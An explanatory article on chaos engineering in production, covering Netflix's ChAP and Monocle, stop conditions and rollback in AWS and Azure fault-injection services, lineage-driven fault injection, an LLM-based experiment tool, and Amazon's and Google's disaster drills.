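If SPS is the same in both groups, the engineer first has to check that the fault took effect. In an example from the 2017 paper by Basiri and colleagues, a fictional engineer tests Gallery, the service that chooses the rows of titles on a customer's screen. She diverts 0.3 per cent of traffic for 30 minutes, half to each group, and makes every call to Gallery fail in the experimental group. For each protected call, ChAP counts successful requests, successful fallbacks and failed fallbacks. The engineer expects many successful requests in the control group and many successful fallbacks in the experimental group. If the experimental group showed no fallbacks, she could not draw any conclusion about Gallery's importance from equal SPS.

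According to slides from a Netflix talk at QCon New York, a software conference, the purposes of ChAP's final analysis include validating the experiment itself, catching anything that live monitoring missed, and finding failures inside a service that did not reach customers.

| Video starts | Other measurements | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both groups | Canary's fallbacks succeed | The prediction survived |
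| Same in both groups | No fallbacks or errors in the canary | The fault probably never took effect |
| Same in both groups | Canary's servers are slow or overloaded | Customers are safe for now, but the service has a weakness |
| Lower in the canary group | Canary's fallbacks fail | The prediction is wrong, and the fallback is the first thing to examine |
| Lower in both groups | Shared service or database in trouble | An outside event, or the experiment has harmed both groups |

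Kayenta's standard method for judging each measurement is the Mann-Whitney U test, according to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*. The test ranks the readings from both copies together and checks whether one copy's readings tend to rank higher, so the readings need not follow a bell curve. Kayenta reports a difference only if it lies outside a margin around zero with 98 per cent confidence.

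A "pass" means only that Kayenta found no statistically significant difference. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23 per cent against the engineers' limit of 20 per cent, but the measurement still passes because the readings are too scattered to rule out chance. A noisy or short experiment therefore passes more easily than a precise one, and a pass does not prove resilience.

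More data reduces this problem but takes time. Spinnaker recommends at least 50 readings per measurement and a three-hour run as a starting point. Tucker reports that ChAP usually gets a solid result in about 45 minutes because it counts customers' video starts every second. Amados's team had only ten minutes between versions of the catalogue. In tests where they deliberately corrupted the data for popular titles, their system detected the damage in 2.5 to 4 minutes using about 0.2 per cent of global traffic. But the canary group had ten times as many errors as the baseline, and smaller differences would take longer to detect. Amados acknowledges that stopping at the first sign of trouble trades some statistical confidence for speed.

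The usual statistical tests assume a single look at the data. An engineer who checks every second and stops at the first bad reading has many chances to be misled by a random fluctuation. Lindon and Malek developed tests for counts, such as errors in a canary, that limit the rate of false alarms however often engineers check.

### Small groups and noisy errors

The number of attempts in each group limits what an engineer can detect. Suppose that in a hypothetical experiment, customers in each group try to start a video 10,000 times, and 0.1 per cent of attempts fail in the baseline group and 0.5 per cent in the canary group, or 10 failures against 50. If attempts fail independently, a count typically varies by about its square root, so the difference between these two varies by about √(10 + 50), or 7.7. The difference here is 40, more than five times as much. If the fault had no effect, chance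 would produce a gap this large less than once in a million experiments.

The same 40 lost videos would not show in SPS. If each group made exactly 10,000 attempts, they would have 9,990 and 9,950 successful starts. But the number of attempts varies by chance, by about 100 in each group, so the difference in starts typically varies by about 140. With groups this size, a fault would have to prevent nearly 3 per cent of the canary group's video starts before an engineer could reliably see it in the starts alone, which is a reason to count failed starts too.

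Now suppose that the fault breaks only one model of television, which 0.1 per cent of customers own. They make about ten of every 10,000 attempts, and if all ten fail, the canary group has about 20 failures and the baseline group 10. Two groups with the same true failure rate and 30 failures between them would split them at least this unevenly about one time in ten, so a test that requires 98 per cent confidence would not detect a difference. SPS falls by ten starts in 10,000, but owners of that television cannot start a stream at all. The 2019 ChAP paper lists this as a known problem that total SPS is unlikely to reveal.

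Engineers could include a larger share of that model's owners in the experiment, but those at Netflix were reluctant to expose more people to a fault that might stop them watching. Engineers could also break the results down by device. Even in a sample of ten, a difference is obvious if all ten fail in one group and none fail in the other, but not if only three fail. However, Netflix runs on thousands of types of device, and a test with a 2 per cent false alarm rate would give about 20 false alarms for every 1,000 types. According to Jones, ChAP can also restrict a fault to one type of device, which helps when engineers already suspect a problem with that type.

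Counting errors can make a small group more visible, because errors are rare and one broken type of device may cause a large share of them. Retries also raise the count. In one test, Tucker found about four reported errors for every lost video start, because each device tried four times and reported every failure. At that rate, the ten failed attempts on the television would produce 40 errors.

But the ChAP team found that this repetition also makes error counts misleading, because a single device that keeps failing can add many errors to whichever group it is in. In the illustrative experiment, one television that failed 40 times would add as many errors as the real fault did in the first example, and it might have been broken for weeks. It would make a harmless fault look serious if it were in the canary group, and it could hide a real fault if it were in the baseline group. The square-root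 rule doesn't help here because it applies only to independent failures, and these all come from one machine.

Netflix's engineers responded by substantially raising the error level at which ChAP stops an experiment, so a real problem that affects few customers can last longer. Counting the customers who met an error, instead of the errors, would remove the effect of repeated attempts, but there would still be very few customers with the rare television. When an automatic ChAP experiment showed a possible weakness, a member of the team spent time confirming that it was real, because service teams would stop trusting the results after too many false alarms.

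## How the harm from an experiment is limited and the experiment stopped

Netflix's engineers acknowledge in the 2019 ChAP paper that any experiment on the live system could cause an incident. They try to keep each experiment's blast radius, the share of customers or systems it can harm, small. They restrict who is exposed to the fault and when experiments may run, choose a measurement that triggers an early stop, and plan how to restore the system.

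Practitioners write more about limiting the harm from experiments than about running them on live systems. Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues (2025), in *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, reviewed 50 blog posts and similar texts on chaos engineering, 32 of them from vendors' websites. Thirty-five discuss how to contain the harm, but only 16 discuss running experiments in production, which Basiri and colleagues made one of their four principles. Several writers recommend experimenting on a test copy because they consider the live system too risky.

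### Who meets the fault

ChAP limits the total traffic that concurrent experiments can affect to 5 per cent in each of Netflix's three regions. Without a limit on the total, a dozen small experiments by different teams could together reach a large share of customers. The bookmarks experiment put 1 per cent of users in each group. Two experiments of this size can run at once if both groups count towards the limit, or five if only the users who meet the fault count.

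ChAP applies a fault to a fixed set of users, so a 1 per cent experiment covers one customer in a hundred. Many tools instead apply it to a percentage of calls, which can affect far more people. AWS's Fault Injection Service, for example, can make a chosen percentage of calls fail in Lambda, Amazon's service for running small pieces of code on request. If loading a page takes 20 such calls and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, about 18 per cent of page loads (1 − 0.99²⁰) include at least one failed call. Retries will hide some of these failures from customers, but probably not all.

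In Azure Chaos Studio, engineers choose targets with selectors, which are named groups of resources. Microsoft's example is all the non-production virtual machines in the eastern United States. Each experiment runs under its own identity and can disturb only the resources that identity has permission to change. But Microsoft has no ready-made roles that grant just enough access for fault injection. Customers have to write their own or assign an existing role, and if that role is broader than the experiment needs, a mistake in the selector can do more damage.

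### When experiments may run

ChAP runs experiments only on weekdays from 9am to 5pm, when engineers are likely to be at work. Some of the writers whom Fossati and colleagues reviewed recommend off-peak hours, when a fault reaches fewer customers. Netflix can largely follow both rules, since most people watch in the evening. A company that sells office software has to choose, because its peak is during office hours. It has more reason to prefer quiet hours if its automatic stop reliably ends a fault within seconds, but it should run experiments while engineers are at work if recovery may need them.

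ChAP also runs no experiments during a failover from one region to the other two. According to the ChAP paper, a failover can break ChAP's assumptions about how many requests a region receives. In the bookmarks example, each copy of the API service had two servers to handle 1.8 servers' worth of requests. If the three regions normally carry equal traffic, each of the remaining two gets 50 per cent more during a failover, and each copy would have to handle 2.7 servers' worth. The copies could then overload, harming customers in the control group as well as those exposed to the fault.

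### How fast the stop reacts

ChAP ends an experiment early if it detects too much harm to customers. It bases this decision on per-second counts of video starts, because Atlas, Netflix's main monitoring system, runs about five minutes behind. The counts come from Mantis, a separate system that processes events from Netflix's services as they arrive, so they are only seconds old.

If customers start 1,000 videos a second, a group of 1 per cent starts ten. If the fault stops every video in that group, 3,000 starts are lost before the failure appears in data that arrive five minutes late, compared with 50 if the data arrive five seconds late. Netflix uses the fast stream only for a few numbers that show whether customers are suffering, and relies on Atlas for the detailed analysis afterwards.

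### Where to set the threshold

ChAP has to stop a harmful experiment quickly, so its stopping test is cruder than the statistical test that Kayenta runs at the end. The engineers have to choose how large a difference between the groups should stop the experiment.

Suppose each group again has ten starts a second, and the software compares the groups' totals for each minute. Each group should have about 600 starts a minute, and chance typically makes the totals differ by about √(600 + 600), or 35. One possible rule is to stop the experiment whenever the canary group is at least 70 starts behind. Chance alone would cause this in about one minute in 46, so a harmless fault would stop a 45-minute experiment more than 60 per cent of the time.

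Raising the limit to 140 starts makes false alarms rare, at fewer than one in 500 such experiments. But a fault that prevents 10 per cent of the canary group's video starts prevents only about 60 a minute, well below the limit. Two times out of three, it would last the full 45 minutes and prevent 2,700 starts. The lower limit would usually have stopped the experiment within three minutes.

Engineers can reduce this conflict by adding a second check over a longer period. Over ten minutes, the same fault reduces starts by about 600, while the difference due to chance typically grows only to about 110. A limit of 440 for the ten-minute totals would therefore catch the fault more than nine times out of ten, with few false alarms. The one-minute check would still end a severe failure quickly.

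This calculation assumes that customers' failures are independent. Error counts violate that assumption, so Netflix had to raise ChAP's error threshold. Netflix's software also does not rerun a failed automatically generated experiment until an engineer has looked at the result, so a harmful fault that does not trigger the stop should not recur every week.

### The stop controls at Amazon and Microsoft

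Amazon's fault injection service lets customers attach stop conditions to an experiment. According to AWS, a stop condition is an alarm in CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, and the experiment ends when the alarm reaches its threshold. Customers can attach several alarms or explicitly choose none. Engineers cannot resume a stopped experiment, but they can start a new one from the same template.

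How quickly an experiment stops depends partly on what is measured. According to Pluralsight, a training company, the standard measurements of virtual machines arrive every 300 seconds, or every 60 if a company turns on detailed monitoring. With the standard setting, an alarm on processor load is about as slow as Atlas was for Netflix. Processor load is also a poor sign of harm to customers. A company can get closer to how ChAP stops experiments by frequently sending CloudWatch its own count of something like completed orders.

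An engineer can also stop an experiment by hand. According to AWS's *Stop an experiment*, Amazon's service completes any unfinished post actions before the experiment stops. These are the steps that follow a fault, such as restarting a machine.

AWS (2024) added a safety lever for emergencies and for periods when a company wants no experiments, such as a sale or a product launch. Each account has one lever in every region. When someone engages it, Amazon's service stops all experiments running in that account and region, including those that span several accounts, and cancels any that someone tries to start. The lever is disengaged by default, and each change requires a written reason. Some experiments may still be running while the lever is being engaged.

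According to Pluralsight, Azure customers who want an experiment to stop automatically have to set up an alert themselves and connect it to an automation that cancels the experiment. Microsoft's *Run and manage an experiment in Azure Chaos Studio* describes a list from which engineers can stop many experiments at once. This doesn't keep anyone from starting another, but an administrator can prevent that by withdrawing people's permission to start experiments. Microsoft's *Permissions and security in Azure Chaos Studio* treats this permission as separate from the permission to cancel them.

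### When the alarm has no data

A fault can interrupt the measurements used to decide when to stop an experiment, for example by cutting off the servers that send them. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* describes four settings, which produce different results when all recent readings are missing.

| Setting | State of the alarm | Likely effect on the experiment |
|---|---|---|
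| Missing (the usual default) | Insufficient data | Continues, since the alarm has not reached its threshold |
| Ignore | Keeps its previous state | Continues if the alarm was quiet before |
| Not breaching | OK | Continues |
| Breaching | Alarm | Stops |

The last column is an inference. AWS's page on stop conditions covers only alarms that reach their threshold, so engineers should not count on an alarm that has no data to end an experiment.

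AWS suggests treating missing data as breaching for an alarm that reverses a software release, if the measurement normally arrives continuously. The same reasoning applies to a stop condition, since stopping a harmless experiment does little damage. AWS gives the opposite advice for alarms that automatically restart or terminate a virtual machine, because measurements sometimes stop arriving from a healthy machine. For a count that exists only when errors occur, AWS recommends "not breaching", because no readings usually means no errors. But then an experiment that cuts off the error reports looks the same as one that causes no errors. Engineers can avoid this ambiguity by counting successes, such as video starts, because that count should never be empty.

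Even with the "breaching" setting, the alarm reacts late. In AWS's example, the alarm requires three bad readings and checks the last five. If a good reading is followed by four missing ones, the alarm stays OK because the good reading still counts. It changes only when all five are missing. With one reading every five minutes, that takes about 25 minutes, long enough for the failing group in the earlier example to lose 15,000 starts. With one reading a minute, it takes five minutes and the group loses 3,000.

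Engineers can make an experiment check that its alarms are in the OK state before it injects the fault, so that it does not start when an alarm has no data. They can also keep the planned duration short, because a two-minute fault ends after two minutes even if no alarm is working. Most of Amazon's timed faults can last from one minute to 12 hours.

### How the system is put back

When ChAP withdraws an experiment's announcement, customers' next requests go to the ordinary servers, which the experiment never changed.

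Faults in machines and networks are harder to undo. To cut off a range of addresses, Amazon's service copies the list of network rules that applies there, adds rules that block traffic and replaces the original with the copy. Afterwards it restores the original list and deletes the copy. If it stops a virtual machine, it can restart it after a set time, but only if the engineer has asked for this. Before the restart is due, the customer's auto-scaling group may terminate the stopped machine and start a new one. The experiment then reports an error unless the engineer has configured it to allow for this. A terminated machine cannot be restarted, so the experiment relies on the automation it is testing to replace it. AWS therefore promises rollback actions only "where possible".

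In Azure, engineers can set how long most faults last and can add further steps. Coughlin, who trains Azure engineers, gives an example of an experiment that ends by restoring the resources' earlier state and settings.

### How the limits fail

A tag on a request limits where the software injects errors, but the consequences can spread to customers whose requests have no tag. Many Netflix services make calls through Hystrix, a library that by default gives each type of call a pool of ten threads, each of which handles one call at a time. Suppose a server makes 100 calls a second to the bookmarks service and each takes 20 milliseconds, so that two threads are busy on average. If engineers delay 1 per cent of these calls by one second, and the timeout is longer than that, the delayed calls occupy about one more thread. If they delay 8 per cent, the delayed calls occupy about eight threads,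 the normal calls occupy the other two, and the pool is full. Hystrix then starts refusing bookmarks calls for every customer on that server.

ChAP avoids this problem by sending the tagged users to their own servers, but those servers still share databases with the rest of the system. Suppose a fallback puts 20 times as much work on a database as the normal call does. Failing the call for 1 per cent of users then adds nearly 20 per cent to the database's load. If the database slows down for everyone, a stop rule that only compares the two groups will not trigger, so the rule also needs to stop the experiment when the region's total video starts fall too far.

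A fault can also break something needed to stop the experiment. Some of Azure's faults rely on an agent, a small program on the target machine that needs a network connection to Chaos Studio. One of these faults disconnects the machine's network. Microsoft notes that this fault blocks only new connections, so an agent with an open connection may still receive the command to cancel, but one that has to reconnect may not. ChAP has a similar weakness, because its withdrawal notice has to travel through Netflix's internal messaging service to Zuul, and an experiment on either one could keep itself from being stopped.

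The program that injects a fault may stop running before it undoes the fault. Harness, which sells fault-injection software, warns about this in its documentation for a fault that shuts down Azure virtual machines. The program that shuts the machines down also restarts them, and if it exits before doing so, someone has to start them by hand.

Amazon gives some faults an expiry time so that they end even if nobody stops them. One action moves traffic out of an availability zone. The instruction to do so lasts only one minute, and Amazon's service has to keep renewing it during the experiment. If the service loses contact, the instruction expires and the traffic returns. Another action stops a database table from copying its changes to other regions by adding a rule that denies access. The rule has an end date, so it stops working even if nobody deletes it. Faults that change network rules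 are less safe, because the block presumably stays in place until somebody restores the original list.

Removing the fault does not always end the failure. AWS warns that MemoryDB, another Amazon database, may take a few minutes to become available again after engineers end a fault that pauses copying between regions. Some failures last far longer than their trigger, for example when retries keep a service overloaded. Stopping an experiment within five seconds therefore limits the harm only if the system then recovers on its own.

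Companies rarely publish accounts of outages that their own experiments caused, so there is no good estimate of how common they are. Google described one in its book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). Its engineers wanted to find out which services had hidden dependencies on a test database, one of about a hundred within a larger system, so they blocked all access to it. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company could not reach important services. The engineers immediately ended the test and tried to undo the permissions change, but could not. They restored access within an hour using another method they had already tested, while developers fixed a flaw in the software library that applications used to reach the database.

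The Google engineers had reviewed the test beforehand and thought its scope was narrow. It covered about 1 per cent of the databases, but this was a poor guide to how many users it could affect, because they did not know how the other services would react. They decided quickly to stop the test, and recovery took most of the hour. They had never tried the rollback procedure in a test environment, and its flaws made the outage longer. One of the texts that Fossati and colleagues reviewed recommends that engineers develop and check their rollback procedures on a test copy of the system before they need them in production.

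## How the faults to inject are chosen

Google's engineers chose a single database to block and misjudged what depended on it. Choosing faults well is difficult partly because there are so many to choose from. A system with 100 components has 100 possible single faults, 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2) and 161,700 sets of three. Each component can be working or broken, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰.

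ChAP usually needs about 45 minutes for a solid result. If engineers ran one experiment at a time for eight hours a day, testing the single faults would take two working weeks, the pairs nearly two years and the sets of three about 60 years. Netflix can run a few experiments at once, but its code changes so often that most results would be out of date before the pairs were finished. Engineers can't ignore combinations, though, because 77 per cent of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied needed more than one triggering event.

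### Random choice and expert choice

Chaos Monkey picks its targets at random, which works well for common weaknesses. Suppose 10 of a system's 100 components have no working fallback. Twenty random single faults will hit at least one of them 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). But if a failure occurs only when two particular components break together, 200 random pairs have about a 4 per cent chance of including the right one. If the failure requires three particular components to break together, 200 random sets of three have about one chance in 800 of including the right set.

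Random choice also wastes experiments on faults that could never harm a customer, as Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) point out in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*. But random choice requires no knowledge of the system, so it can hit a weakness nobody suspected.

The usual alternative is to have an expert choose the faults. According to Alvaro and Tymon's *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, chaos engineers study records of requests passing through the system, meet the teams that run the services, and form a mental picture of how the system copes with faults. They then choose the faults that seem most likely to defeat it. An expert can find an obscure combination of faults this way, but has to repeat the work whenever the services change, and the mental picture stays in one person's head. Jepsen, a fault-injection tool for databases, is an extreme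 case of reliance on an expert. Anyone can use it, but as far as Alvaro and Tymon knew, its inventor, Kyle Kingsbury, had found every bug credited to it.

### Ranking by importance

Netflix first let its service teams design their own ChAP experiments, but few teams did so regularly. The ChAP team then built Monocle, a program that collects information about services and uses it to generate experiments. The 2019 ChAP paper explains how Monocle works.

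Monocle lists the dependencies of each service. A dependency is either a client, the code that calls another service, or a Hystrix command, which wraps such code and can add a timeout and a fallback. Monocle gathers this information from Netflix's monitoring data, traces of individual requests, and the running servers, which it queries for settings such as timeouts. Engineers found some mistakes just by seeing this information in one place. In one of the paper's examples, a command gives up after 1,000 milliseconds although the client inside it may take up to 4,000.

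For each dependency, Monocle can generate three experiments:

- **Failure.** Calls return an error.
- **Delay just inside the timeout.** Monocle subtracts the response time that 99 per cent of calls achieve from the longest timeout, with a 5 per cent margin. If the timeout is 1,000 milliseconds and 99 per cent of calls finish within 100, the added delay is roughly 900. Most calls still succeed, but each one occupies a thread for much longer.
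- **Delay beyond the timeout.** The delay is the longest timeout plus 5 per cent, or 1,050 milliseconds here. The caller has to wait for the timeout before it can use its fallback.

Monocle decides which dependencies to test first by giving each a criticality score, the product of four numbers.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of dependency | 1 for a client, 100 for a Hystrix command |
| Largest share of incoming requests that used it in the past week | 0 if under 0.1%, 10 if under 1%, 100 if under 10%, otherwise 1,000 |
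| Retries | 1 plus the configured number of retries |
| Interactions | For a command, the number of clients it wraps; for a client, the number of commands that wrap it |

A Hystrix command that 40 per cent of requests use, with one retry and two clients inside it, scores 100 × 1,000 × 2 × 2 = 400,000. Here the factors reflect, in order, the type of dependency, its share of requests, its retries and the number of clients inside it. If only 9 per cent of requests used the command, it would score 40,000. A client that 40 per cent of requests use, with one retry and one command around it, scores 1 × 1,000 × 2 × 1 = 2,000. Commands get a weight of 100 and clients a weight of 1 because the ChAP team wanted to check fallbacks first.

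The score only ranks dependencies, and it does so in coarse steps. A rise in use from 9.9 to 10 per cent of requests multiplies the score by ten. A dependency used by fewer than one request in 1,000 scores zero, and Monocle runs only experiments with a positive score, so it never tests that dependency, even if those few requests matter a great deal.

Monocle then multiplies the criticality score by 3 for a failure experiment, 2 for a delay inside the timeout and 1 for a delay beyond it. The three experiments on the command in the example score 1,200,000, 800,000 and 400,000, so they all come before any experiment on the command that 9 per cent of requests use, whose highest score is 120,000.

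The last factor is a safety score of +1 or −1. A negative score keeps an experiment from running. Monocle gives −1 if its information about the dependency is out of date, if the dependency is a client not wrapped in a Hystrix command, or if an engineer has put the dependency on an exclusion list or recorded that losing it reduces video starts, downloads, logins or sign-ups. It also rules out failure experiments on a dependency that has no fallback. If a fallback is configured, Monocle checks monitoring data for evidence that it has worked before.

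These rules protect customers and avoid experiments that would only confirm that a dependency has no protection. But they also mean that Monocle mainly tests dependencies that already look sound and skips the most fragile ones. Even if every experiment passes, engineers still do not know how many customers the loss of an excluded dependency would affect, or whether the failure would spread to other services. The ChAP team acknowledges that automatic selection covers fewer faults than engineers who knew the individual services could test. Monocle also breaks one dependency at a time, so it does not search for pairs of failures that are harmful together.

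### Reasoning backwards from success

*Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein, 2015) proposes a way to search for combinations of faults that cause failures without trying them all. In database research, "lineage" is the record of the data and messages that produced a result. The method starts with a request that succeeded and works out why it did. A fault-tolerant system has several ways to reach the same good result, so a set of faults can cause a failure only if it blocks all of them, and engineers can skip every other set.

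Alvaro and colleagues illustrate this with a storage system that keeps copies of each write. A simplified version has two replicas, A and B, and a write survives if at least one working replica has it. There are four possible faults: A crashes, B crashes, the network loses the first message to A, or it loses the first message to B. These faults can combine in 16 ways. The engineers consider at most one crash and assume that later messages arrive.

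1. The software records a normal run. The write survived because A received it and stayed up, and also because B received it and stayed up.
2. It turns these reasons into a logical formula. To destroy the write, faults must make this true: (A crashes or its message is lost) and (B crashes or its message is lost).
3. A standard program called a SAT solver finds the sets of faults that satisfy the formula. No single fault does. The smallest sets contain one fault for each replica, which gives four pairs, and the limit on crashes rules out one of them.
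4. The software tests one of the remaining three, in which A crashes and the network loses the message to B. If the write disappears, it has found a bug. Suppose instead that the sender gets no reply, tries B again and succeeds. The retry is a new reason for success, and only a crash of B could remove it, so the software adds "and B crashes" to the formula.
5. Only one of the pairs still fits: B crashes and the network loses the message to A. The software tests it, and the sender's retry to A succeeds. To destroy the write, both replicas would now have to crash, which the engineers have excluded. The search ends after two experiments.

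The search never tests the loss of both first messages, because it assumes that the retries recorded in the other two runs would also happen in that case.

Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein built a prototype, Molly, and ran it on 14 fault-tolerant systems. It found critical bugs in seven. For the other seven, it guaranteed that no such bug existed in runs up to a set length, for the kinds of fault considered. In many cases it needed about a tenth as many runs as random injection. One of the bugs it found, in the widely used messaging system Kafka, was one Kingsbury had already found by hand.

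The guarantee covers only the faults on the list. A textbook protocol for sending a message to a group of machines is correct if machines can crash but the network never loses a message. When message loss was added to the possible faults, Molly found a way to make the protocol fail.

### The trial at Netflix

Molly could test only programs written in a research language, Dedalus, and Netflix had too many services to rewrite. Alvaro and colleagues instead used Netflix's traces, which list the services that handled each request. A trace of a normal request does not show the fallbacks because they did not run. The software therefore had to discover them through experiments. For example, it would fail the ratings service for one request. If the customer noticed nothing, the new trace would show which fallback had taken over, and the software would add it to its model.

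Netflix could not replay a request under different faults because its data and code were always changing. Alvaro and colleagues therefore treated all requests that used the same set of services as repeats of one request. They trained a program to predict which services a new request would use, based on details such as the web address and type of device.

The team also needed a reliable way to tell whether a request had succeeded. Some services returned the standard success code along with an error that the customer could see, so the team relied on reports from customers' devices. They tried each set of faults on several requests and counted a bug only if more than 75 per cent of the requests failed. Some faults cut off the reports, so the team treated a lack of reports as a failure.

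The trial covered App Boot, the request that loads the Netflix app and its first list of videos. About 100 services could be involved, so there were roughly 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of faults. In one early experiment, the software failed a cache that stored the finished list, but the request succeeded because other services put the list together again. From then on, whenever the software failed that cache, it also failed at least one of those services. It covered App Boot in just under 200 experiments and found 11 critical failures that could keep people from watching, several of which required a combination of faults. The slides for Alvaro and Andrus's talk *monkeys in lab coats* list six critical bugs from 200 experiments, while those for the sequel, *monkeys in lab coats ii*, list 11, and neither set explains the difference.

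Comparing 200 experiments with 2¹⁰⁰ exaggerates the saving, since nobody would try every combination. Engineers could have found every failure that needed only one fault by failing each of the 100 services in turn, which would have taken 100 experiments. The method was most useful for failures that needed several faults, because random choice would typically take thousands of attempts to hit even one particular pair. Alvaro and colleagues do not say how many of the 11 failures needed several faults, and they did not run a random search for comparison. Their 75 per cent rule would also have missed a combination that stopped half of the affected requests. They called the results preliminary.

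The search software company Elastic used the method while designing a new way to copy data between machines. In *Growing a protocol*, Ramasubramanian, Dahlgren and colleagues describe a model with one primary machine and two replicas. The software found that if the primary crashed after a write had reached only one replica, and the other replica became the new primary, the two replicas' data would differ permanently.

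A fault that once exposed a bug makes a poor permanent test. Suppose a system makes its lowest-numbered machine the leader and mishandles the leader's crash. Engineers find the bug by crashing machine 1 and keep that crash as a test. If a later version makes the highest-numbered machine the leader, crashing machine 1 no longer crashes the leader, so the test passes although the bug is still there. Engineers therefore have to choose the faults again for each version.

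Lineage-driven fault injection ignores the order in which messages arrive, so it can miss failures that depend on both a fault and timing.

### Experiments written by language models

A language model can attempt the expert's job of reading about a system and guessing where it is weak. *ChaosEater* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) describes a system that uses language models for the whole cycle of testing a Kubernetes application, from choosing the fault to repairing the weakness. The system reads the configuration files that define the application.

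1. Language models summarise the files and list possible weaknesses.
2. They choose measures of normal service, write scripts to check them, and set a threshold for each from its current value.
3. They invent a scenario, such as a cyberattack or a surge of shoppers on Black Friday, and pick faults to imitate it from those that Chaos Mesh offers.
4. Chaos Mesh injects the faults. The scripts run before and after, and during the fault if the plan calls for it.
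5. If a script fails, a model reads the logs and edits the configuration files. The experiment then runs again, until every script passes or the system reaches its limit of three attempts.

Ordinary code decides whether a script has passed, so the model cannot skew that decision towards a favourable result. But a model also writes the scripts, and a badly chosen threshold could let a weak system pass.

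Kikuta and colleagues tested ChaosEater on two applications, each with a known weakness they had put there. One was a single Nginx web server that had two configuration files and was set never to restart after a crash. The other was Sock Shop, a demonstration online shop with 29 files, in which the front end had one copy and every other service had two. They ran ChaosEater five times on each application, using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

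| | Nginx | Sock Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of the model | $0.21 | $0.84 |
| Average time | 11 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Runs completed without a software error | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Runs that repaired the planted weakness | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

In the fifth Sock Shop run, the application passed the experiment that ChaosEater had designed, so ChaosEater changed nothing and the front end still had only one copy. Kikuta and colleagues count this run as a valid cycle but leave it out of their averages. They are also confident that engineers would cost more, although they did not measure how long engineers take.

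Two outside engineers and three language models rated one run for each application, and all gave every stage at least 3 out of 5. The reviewers suggested more cycles and more complex faults, such as one that spreads through several services.

These weaknesses were easy to find, because a single copy and a rule against restarting are visible in the configuration files. A simple program that checks files against a list of known mistakes could have found them without injecting any fault. The five runs on each application also used the same settings, chosen to make the model's output as repeatable as possible, so they are little evidence of how ChaosEater would do on other systems. Kikuta and colleagues report that it fails to find new hidden problems in systems that are already fairly resilient, which is where an expert or a systematic search is most useful.

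Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri (2025) report the same results in *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, a shorter paper from later that year. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better, but they tuned their instructions only for GPT-4o. ChaosEater can repair configuration files but not application code, and they limit it to development environments for security reasons. Before using it on a live system, they would want tighter control over how far its faults can spread, a separate system to monitor it, and safeguards against attackers using it to damage the services it tests.

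## Company-wide disaster drills at Amazon, Google and Facebook

An experiment on one service tests how software responds to a fault. When Netflix engineers make the bookmarks service fail for 1 per cent of users, the fallback needs no human action. But when a whole site is lost, people have to notice the alerts, find the instructions, log in, reach colleagues in other teams and sometimes get permission to spend money. Any of these steps can fail even if all the software works as designed.

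Companies test these steps with game days, scheduled exercises in which staff respond to a deliberately caused failure. Krishnan (2012), in *Weathering the Unexpected*, describes the drills she ran at Google and argues that a company has to test its systems and business processes together, because a working system is of little use without the people who run it. Google therefore keeps some essential staff, experts and managers out of its drills to find out whether anyone else has their knowledge.

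A drill has no control group and is too expensive to repeat every week, so it produces a list of problems rather than a measured difference. The list is enough for many findings, such as a conference line that refuses the 41st caller, because they are obvious without a statistical test.

### Amazon's GameDay

Jesse Robbins, a trained firefighter, was responsible for the availability of Amazon's websites in the early 2000s and had the official title "Master of Disaster". Fire crews cannot choose when a fire starts, so they drill regularly to stay competent. As Amazon's sites grew, their failures became larger and more complex. Robbins thought the company could either spend whatever it took to make its equipment more reliable or accept that equipment fails and practise for it. Amazon's executives soon accepted the second option. A few big outages had recently made people receptive, and the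 company was used to refining its procedures in its warehouses.

Robbins named the program GameDay. According to his own account, an exercise ran roughly like this:

1. Briefings across the company announced the scale of the coming exercise, for example the destruction of a data centre. Staff did not know which data centre or exactly when, but they usually had a few months to prepare.
2. Teams used that time to find and remove single points of failure, meaning parts whose loss alone would stop their service.
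3. On the day, the organisers cut the power to a real facility without notice. For one exercise Robbins wrote a minute-by-minute timetable of a fire and the fire service's response. Posing as building staff, the organisers then phoned the operations team with updates.
4. Staff received a notification through the normal incident process, unless their own monitoring had already alerted them, and followed their usual procedures wherever those led.

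Some exercises knocked out the monitoring that staff needed to see the failure. Robbins calls such problems latent defects, because they stay hidden until a failure exposes them. He wanted the drills to be as realistic as possible, partly to reveal the private machines that some administrators kept for emergencies. More defects appeared during recovery. At companies he advised after leaving Amazon in 2006, engineers sometimes had to install software on 1,000 new machines at once and found that their installation system could not handle that many.

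In USENIX's *GameDay*, an account of a talk he gave to system administrators, Robbins advises beginners to start with small failures, announce them in advance and let the team prepare. Once the team has built up trust, he says, it can turn off the part of the system everyone is most afraid to turn off.

Months of notice make a drill less like a real disaster. Passing the drill shows that a company can cope after preparing, which is weaker evidence that it could cope with an unannounced failure. But Robbins considered the preparation one of the ways GameDay makes a company more resilient, and a single point of failure that a team removes before the drill stays removed afterwards.

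### Google's DiRT

According to *Google DiRT*, an O'Reilly book chapter, Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, founded the Disaster Recovery Testing program (DiRT) in 2006. It began with role-playing exercises, especially about catastrophes and natural disasters. By 2012 it was an annual event that ran around the clock for three or four days and occupied hundreds of staff. They learned three or four months ahead which week or month to expect it.

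Krishnan recommends starting small, as Google did. The first version of Google's drills covered only the most important customer-facing services. Every major team had to write a safe test that caused no disruption. The organisers accepted some tests they knew were not very useful because they wanted teams to take part, but they tolerated fewer of these in later years. Each team tested failures of its own service, and the disaster that was supposed to connect the tests existed only in theory.

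The first major outage that Google tested was the loss of the servers that managed its source code. Several critical functions turned out to depend on those servers and to have no second copy. As engineers fixed these problems, the organisers moved on to a larger disaster, an earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Google has its headquarters.

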